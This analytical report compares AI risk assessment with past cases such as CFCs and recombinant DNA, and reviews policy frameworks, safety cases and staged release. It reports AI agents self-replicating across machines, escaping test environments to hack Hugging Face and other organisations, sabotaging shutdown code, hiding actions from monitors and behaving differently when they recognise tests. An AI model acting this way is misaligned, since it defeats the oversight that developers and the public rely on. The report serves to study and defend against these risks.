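When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, keep and alter them. The model then resembles a durable chemical, except that even CFC-12 slowly breaks down, while copied files need not decay at all. If a developer publishes one model a year for ten years and then stops, all ten remain in circulation.

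CFC-12 is the closest match to AI among the earlier cases, but an imperfect one. A CFC molecule does damage without further human action, but a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, and running the largest models requires expensive hardware. An old model may also become less dangerous as people fix the weaknesses it could exploit. However, anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, whereas nobody could make CFC-12 more harmful at home.

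### An agent that copies itself

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, on other machines without human supervision. The closest comparison is an engineered bacterium. The number of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody deletes it.

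Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives figures for one such agent. It found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited that weakness 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time with the help of some ready-made tools. The overall success rate is the product of these, about 37%. Three attempts per copy would be enough to pass the threshold of one new copy each, since 3 × 0.37 is 1.1. If real machines were a thousand times harder to enter, each copy would need about 2,700 attempts. Software might be able to make that many, so a low success rate per attempt is weak reassurance.

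The safety group Palisade Research ran the best-known tests and published them as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). It instructed agents to break into deliberately vulnerable computers and start a working model on them. According to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The Qwen model succeeded in 33% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%, but Claude was installing Qwen because Anthropic keeps Claude's own weights private. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes the successful models as copying their own weights, which is true only of Qwen.

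Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would attract attention. Another expert says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate.

Smaller models weaken that objection. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests on cheap household devices, which few people monitor. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion weights could do the separate steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 completed it in a simplified test with some security steps removed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon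 usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers also ran a fairly large model, slowly, across 15 television boxes. The researchers estimate that a model small enough for such devices could replicate by the end of 2026 if progress continues.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics object that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere. This matters because whoever runs a central model can stop every agent that relies on it by switching it off. Anthropic also gains if people distrust open models, because it sells closed models that compete with them.

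Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, says the threat from self-replicating AI is less novel than it seems. Ordinary malicious software already spreads widely, and Cybernews mentions a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. AI might add the ability to work out how to enter an unfamiliar device. In tests so far, agents have copied models across weakly defended machines when researchers told them to. None of these tests shows an agent copying models on its own initiative, or surviving for long against people trying to remove it.

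### Slow harm

An AI agent that spread like a bacterium would be a sudden danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow one that needs no runaway agent. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without human work. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

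If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, firms and governments would no longer depend on people's work. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and governments would face the same pressure from rival countries. Attempts to repair one system could weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work.

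Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence over what the economy produces and what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as passive. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He is right that a smooth decline without resistance is unlikely, but resistance need not change the result, and he grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments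 suppress unrest, which would make past revolts less reassuring.

#### A comparison with ozone loss

Like ozone depletion, a loss of human influence to AI would be a by-product of things people want. In both cases, each sale adds very little to the harm, and nobody intends the total. But a loss of human influence would weaken the voters and officials who would have to reverse it, whereas governments were at least as able to ban CFCs in 1987 as in 1974, and they knew more. Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with gases that did the same job, while with AI the harm comes from the job itself, which is replacing human labour.

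The other large difference is that there is no agreed way to measure a loss of human influence to AI. Scientists argued about the cause of the ozone hole, but the readings from Halley Bay soon convinced them that the ozone loss was real. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that outside reference points for human influence are lacking, and suggest tracking the shares of the economy going to labour and to AI, as well as the complexity of laws.

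*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a single number for culture, a weighted sum of four scores: how much popular culture people make, how much of its selection they control, how much they deal with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. Each country would choose its own weights.

Suppose the four scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, and a few years later the first has fallen to 0.7 while the second, for selection, has risen to 0.4. If one country weights the scores equally, its index falls from 0.65 to 0.625. If another gives selection a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its index rises from 0.44 to 0.49. The two countries would disagree about whether people had lost influence, even with identical data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that the assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence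 matter.

Researchers can measure narrower effects, such as those on individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs of disempowerment, such as users treating the AI as an authority or apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment rose over time in conversations on which users had given feedback, though the cause is uncertain. This monitoring is useful, but it would not show whether a parliament or a labour market had stopped responding to people.

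The record of labour's share of income may be the closest equivalent to the Halley Bay ozone record, because it is long and fairly steady, so a large fall would stand out. But it measures only income, and people could lose their wages and keep their votes, or the reverse. The lack of a measure of gradual disempowerment makes it hard to detect or disprove, but is not evidence against it. In 1957, a small loss of ozone in the upper stratosphere could have gone unnoticed because nobody was measuring ozone there accurately enough.

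### Where the earlier cases give no guidance

The CFC-12 tested on guinea pigs in the 1930s was the same gas that leaked from refrigerators, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar until 2015, when regulators exposed software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could look for it, whereas a model may learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it.

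A clean test result is less reassuring if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency and a test reveals it 90% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test 60% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test reveals the tendency only 36% of the time, and a clean result leaves a chance of about 7%. Repeating the test helps little if the model recognises it by the same clues each time. In the 1970s, NIH scientists could inject mice with the viral DNA alone to show that their experiment was able to give a positive result. An equivalent check is much harder to find for a model that recognises tests.

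AI also changes during the assessment, whereas a CFC-12 molecule made in 1985 was identical to one made in 1930. Palisade's paper cites an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported a slower doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks in late 2025. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but few people might still use a model by the end of a two-year study like those for chemicals.

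Unlike a refrigerant, an AI model can take part in its own assessment. Developers can have it write tests, look for weaknesses and read records of its own behaviour. But a model can also use these abilities to obstruct the assessment, and Futurism mentions a study in which some models sabotaged code meant to shut them down. Even an honest AI checker may share the blind spots of the model it checks if both had similar training, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's.

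### Is any bounding argument available?

Physicists could assess whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air by comparing energy gained with energy lost. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that no similar calculation exists for advanced AI, whose capabilities they call "unbounded", because nobody understands the calculations inside a model well enough and some abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used it. They want one international laboratory to develop the most advanced systems under strict security, with a ban on such work everywhere else.

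*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can help rule out one danger, that an AI model could replicate by itself. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on other computers and staying there. A model that cannot do all the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but the institute does not claim that a model which passes every task could replicate in the real world.

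This argument is reasonable but weaker than the physicists'. Any nuclear fire in air must obey the energy balance, whereas people chose the list of tasks, and an agent might find a route that is not on it. The bound also goes out of date as models improve. The five models in the original study did not pose a credible threat, but they already succeeded at many of the component tasks.

Others look to hardware for a limit on how far an AI agent can spread. An agent of 100 gigabytes, the size O'Reilly gives, would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, so its size limits its spread only where somebody is watching the traffic. Smaller models would take even less time to send.

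Natural precedent helps even less. Hausenloy and colleagues remark that humans are human-level systems that have not single-handedly wiped out humanity. That precedent fails for AI because no human can make a thousand copies of himself overnight, as an AI might.

Both answers can be right because they concern different claims. Assessors can sometimes argue that a particular model lacks a particular ability on a given date, but nobody has an argument that limits everything AI might do. Gradual disempowerment is especially hard to rule out by pointing to a missing ability, because it only requires AI to do ordinary jobs well.

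### The dispute over analogies

Authors use the older cases for different purposes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares ozone loss with the carbon emissions of data centres, because both harm people who had no part in causing them. Chin's example of gradual loss of control is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. Chin's point is that the shift to automated trading had taken years, but the quick rebound makes the crash an odd match for a loss of influence that is supposed to be permanent.

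Ho and colleagues suggest an expert panel modelled partly on the IPCC and the UN panel that assesses ozone, and a standards body that might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. They warn that AI may change too fast for that body to keep its standards up to date.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon, because it has so many uses. Nuclear weapons also require physical material that inspectors can count. For AI, regulators could measure computing power instead, and Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training above a set amount of it outside the laboratory they propose. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four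 years later, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs stays roughly the same. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the limit should fall over time, but this would bring more and more ordinary computing under control.

Comparisons can also shape policy before anyone checks them. In a 2023 review, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected more than 50 metaphors for AI and warned against using them unreflectively. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of metaphor influences which policies people prefer. Jedlička uses history only to suggest patterns worth looking for. That seems the right limit, since an assessor can use the ozone story to think of asking where a published model ends up, but not to estimate how likely the model is to do harm.

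Using Asilomar as a model for AI raises a different problem, because it may lead to the wrong policy. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre to agree on principles. But Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues had argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the original meeting was a poor model for governing a technology, because scientists defined the problem narrowly and left the public out. AI developers at a similar meeting might design good containment for an agent that copies itself, but they would have much less claim to decide how far AI should replace other people's work.

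## What do AI developers and governments assess before release, and what would they miss?

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, defines a systemic risk by three features. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It affects the EU market significantly, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it can spread at scale from a model into the products that other companies build with it.

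This legal definition does not require the harm to last, so a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that ended within a month could qualify. The harm must depend on the most advanced capabilities, which excludes even permanent harm from ordinary models. The EU's guidance lists irreversibility as a "contributing" characteristic, along with others such as speed.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety guidance expected these rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

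### The European Code of Practice

That guidance is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to follow five steps before they put an advanced model on the market, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

1. Identify the risks. Every company has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others and writes scenarios for each risk.
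2. Analyse them. The company tests the model, traces how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.
3. Judge whether they are acceptable. The company compares the model with risk tiers it has defined in advance and adds a safety margin. The model must still be below at least one tier for each of the four risks.
4. Mitigate them. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then repeats the assessment.
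5. Report to the EU's AI Office. The report explains why the company went ahead and what would make its reasoning invalid.

On paper, these requirements are more demanding than the assessments of CFCs or nuclear war. Companies have to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which gives them some chance of finding a pathway they had omitted. After release, they have to give independent evaluators access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The safety margin has to allow for how accurate similar past assessments were.

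But companies choose their own tiers, and a probability estimate can be as vague as "unlikely". The code also lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither works for a model with open weights.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes release decisions under its own *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development.

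OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion gives irreversibility more weight than the EU definition does. But the measurability criterion would have excluded ozone loss in 1930, because nobody then knew what to measure.

A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not specified what it would do when a model reached Critical. The question became practical on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.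 On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it began a limited release with the most dangerous cyber functions restricted. It later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic followed similar reasoning in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Treating this uncertainty as if the threshold had been reached puts the burden of proof on the developer, although the developer still decides what evidence is enough to rule out a danger.

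A company can also change its own rules. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the early policies it compared all set conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

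Governments can partly check these judgements. The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the American centre found flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. Neither body can block a release, so their influence depends on developers giving them access and acting on their findings.

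### From a test score to a risk

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. In the terms of chemical risk assessment, it measures hazard. The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, what other obstacles they face and how well the safeguards work.

Suppose tests show that a model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out a damaging cyberattack from 1% to 3%. If 10 people try each year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the model makes attacks so easy that 1,000 people try, the expected number is 30. If safeguards then stop 90% of those people from using the model, and they try without it at the original 1% success rate, the number falls to 12. The expected number of successful attacks differs by a factor of up to 100 across these three cases, although the test result is the same.

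Developers bridge this gap with threat models, which describe who might cause harm and by what steps. Testing an AI model is fairly objective, but most of a threat model comes from expert judgement.

#### A trial with novices

OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. In a large experiment, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether models with this kind of dangerous capability on paper would help beginners at a laboratory bench. They published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

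The team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

The trial is good evidence that access to AI with high scores on written questions did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough calculation puts the 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate between a drop of about 9 percentage points and a rise of 6. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none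 of these differences was statistically significant.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants used models from mid-2025, which companies had already replaced by the time the paper appeared. Newer models may help more by giving better instructions, or beginners' lack of practical skill may still limit how much they help. Only another trial could settle this, and it would also take months. The original trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the skills the beginners lacked.

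### Limits of the tests

Developers have evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, trained two models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers varied how often this happened and found that recognising the test made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

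Newer results in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* come from models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore remain useful for comparing models, but nobody can estimate how often a model will misbehave after release by applying a simple correction to its test results.

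Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reports that a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had done so well on most automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show it was below the next threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Because they worked for Anthropic, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers would be.

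Short tests can miss problems that appear only in long conversations. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that testing a model with single questions and measuring its refusal rate may not reveal how it behaves in use. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request may answer it after a user gradually changes the context.

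Most of this evidence comes from the developers, and Kumari notes that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. OpenAI has published figures for how well its successive models predict text, which it hopes could become part of a common measure of progress. But the figures come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

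### When a test becomes the exposure

In July 2026, tests of dangerous capabilities caused harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of models without their usual safeguards, including one it had not released. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including answers to the test.

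METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

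OpenAI had also withdrawn another unreleased model from internal use after it got onto the internet and publicly posted test results that staff had told it to keep private. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly, the earliest in April.

None of these incidents is known to have caused lasting, worldwide harm, but they show that first exposure can come before release, even during the safety assessment. NIH scientists could use a mouse virus in their worst-case experiment, but developers who test for dangerous hacking skills need to test the actual model, so they have no equally harmless substitute.

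#### Models used inside the company

AI companies use many of their advanced models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. Employees may give these models access to the company's code, messages and computers. Some researchers use versions without safeguards, which an insider could misuse or an outsider could steal. Transformer also describes a subtler danger, that a model writing the code for experiments on its successor could hide or alter inconvenient results.

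European law largely leaves this stage out. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. But companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If large developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use, a California law requires them to send summaries of those assessments to the state.

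OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with the European and Californian rules. The assessments it describes apply to models deployed externally. They apply to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls. It acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training run and internal use in which models had access to tools. It paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its systems. Software now monitors models for signs of trouble as they work, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. It will help to shorten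 an incident, but a model could copy files within seconds, before an alert is issued.

### Estimating the chance of an escape

Engineers at nuclear power stations use probabilistic risk assessment to combine the chances of separate failures. They draw the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent tries to leave its test environment in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The barriers fail in 1 of 100 attempts, and the monitors miss 1 in 10 of the agents that get through. The chance of an undetected escape is then one in a million per run. A company that makes 100,000 runs a year would have about a 10% chance of at least one such escape.

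That estimate assumes the failures are independent. If an agent skilled enough to break through the barriers can always hide from the monitors too, the chance of an undetected escape per run is ten times higher, and the chance of at least one in a year rises to 63%. The calculation also leaves out any route that nobody thought to put in the diagram.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think such diagrams may be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe could involve complicated interactions between technology, companies and politics. They recommend combining several methods, including anonymous rounds of expert forecasting. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% wanted AI companies to assess risks before deployment and 94% before training.

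The diagrams are still useful even when the final probability is unreliable. In the example, they show that the company should find out whether its barriers and monitors fail together before it spends money improving either one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to industries where failures can kill people. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following a fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

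A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot affect anyone outside the company. The developer could support this claim with three arguments:

- The computers have no working connection to the internet. The evidence would be failed attempts by other powerful models to find one.
- Monitors would notice an escape attempt. The evidence would be how often they caught staged attempts.
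- Staff could stop the run in time. The evidence would be timed drills.

Critics can then attack each part separately. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings, which would have refuted the first argument. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, which would support the third argument.

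Eight days after that incident, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and software rewards its successes. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says it is working towards full safety cases and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review each case and that any one of them could veto the run.

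The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. A review before employees use a model comes much closer to first exposure than one just before public release. But all the managers with a veto work for the company, so they share its interest in going ahead.

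Safety cases can also give false confidence. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer with a release date to meet could likewise write a safety case to document a conclusion it had already reached.

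### Harms without a test

Most assessments look for a dangerous ability in one model or for a single disastrous event. Chin notes that developers typically test for help with weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The Code of Practice also mentions the environment, economic security and concentration of power, but only as examples to consider when listing possible risks. None of the frameworks above requires a test for these persistent, global harms:

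| Harm | Closest current assessment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | tests for loss of control and manipulation | the combined effect of many obedient models replacing people's work |
| Build-up of open-weight models | a separate assessment of each new model | what all the copies in circulation could do together, and for how long |
| Interactions between different companies' agents | tests of one company's agents | behaviour that appears only when agents from many companies meet |
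| Climate damage and arms races | general guidance to consider wider effects | how much one more model adds to either |
| Lasting harm from products designed with AI | tests for help with weapons | slow harm from products that people make in good faith |

Gradual disempowerment falls outside even the European category of loss of control, which concerns people's ability to direct, change or switch off a model. A society could become dependent on AI while still being able to switch off every individual model. The Californian law covers only catastrophic risks that arise from a single incident, so it would also miss harm that accumulates over decades.

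The changes since October 2026 mostly concern agents that escape or misbehave. This focus is understandable after the summer's incidents, and those dangers are easier to test for. By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders had gone further, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a well-behaved system if they no longer understood what it was doing. But they suggested basing the first limit on whether people can monitor the models, a test that would not reveal slow effects on society.

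The last row of the table is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Developers check whether a model would help someone make a poison or a weapon. If Thomas Midgley had asked an AI model in 1930 for a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable, the model could have suggested CFC-12 and still passed those checks.

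## Which practices from the earlier cases could be applied to AI?

People who assessed chemicals, organisms and the atmosphere developed six practices that could fill some gaps in AI assessment. AI developers or governments have tried versions of four: reviews before training, worst-case experiments, staged release and scientific panels. They have hardly tried the other two, which are reviewing a model because its release cannot be undone and measuring social conditions before AI changes them.

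### A gate before training

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted to stop the work before anyone made one. The equivalent for AI is a review that a developer must pass before starting a large training run, with further reviews before employees and then the public use the model. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such reviews a requirement of US law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before internal use, and that a regulator could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. OpenAI's September guidelines would leave such reviews to the company's own managers.

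The incidents of summer 2026 are good evidence for requiring a review early in development, because unreleased models caused them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Outsiders can check those procedures before training starts. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do such work itself, but the dates of the incidents support it.

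Before a model is trained, reviewers can ask whether the containment would hold if the model turned out several times as capable as expected, since developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. Reviewers can also require tests during training. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts gains from better methods), even in the middle of training. If a run needs 16 units of computing, tests after 1 and 4 units take place at 6% and 25% of the total. An ability that appears after the second test could still go unnoticed until training ends.

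### Triggers based on spread and recall

Exposure-based screening flags chemicals based on how long they last and how far they spread. A similar rule for AI would require a full review of any model, regardless of its test scores, if many people will have copies and the developer cannot recall them.

None of the main AI frameworks works this way. The EU AI Act comes closest, since regulators may consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. But the Act also exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties that apply to models a developer can withdraw, even though nobody can recall an open-source model once it is released.

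Capability tests measure an open model as it was on the day of publication. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, for less than $200. People also write better tools for a model after its release. A low score is therefore weak evidence about what copies of the model will do in three years, but they will still be impossible to recall.

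Such a rule could flag many harmless models, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. A minimum size would make the work manageable. If it left 200 models a year to review, and each review took two people one month, the reviews would occupy about 33 people full time. A flag would lead only to a review, so a false one would delay a harmless model by weeks rather than block it. However, the models that run on cheap household devices are small, so regulators would have to lower the minimum size as small models improved.

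### Worst-case experiments under containment

When NIH scientists fed mice bacteria that carried a tumour virus's DNA, they made the conditions as favourable to infection as they could. AI developers can run a similar worst-case test by removing a model's safeguards, training it to do harm and giving it good tools. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss models. They trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and this result contributed to the decision to publish.

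During its pause in September 2026, OpenAI ran a different worst-case experiment, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

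The agents' success shows that the experiment could give a positive result. But such a test can itself let agents out. Developers can reduce this danger by starting with weaker models, running them on machines with no physical network connection, and having them attack copies of real software. They can also plant a known flaw. If the agents miss it, their failure to escape elsewhere is not very reassuring.

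Tests on isolated machines cannot reproduce everything a model would encounter outside them, and the company running the tests may overlook its own mistakes. In an earlier pilot review, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

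### Staged release with stopping rules

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and said before the last that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it had not said beforehand how much misuse would make it stop. A stopping rule for a model should specify how many incidents would halt the release, the period over which to count them, and who decides.

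The number of serious incidents possible at the next stage of a release depends on how much larger that stage is. Suppose a small group uses a model for 10,000 sessions without a serious incident. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 30 incidents in 100,000 sessions, or 3,000 in 10 million. A developer therefore has to expand slowly or make sure that each incident does little damage. Counting early incidents doesn't help with harms that take years to appear.

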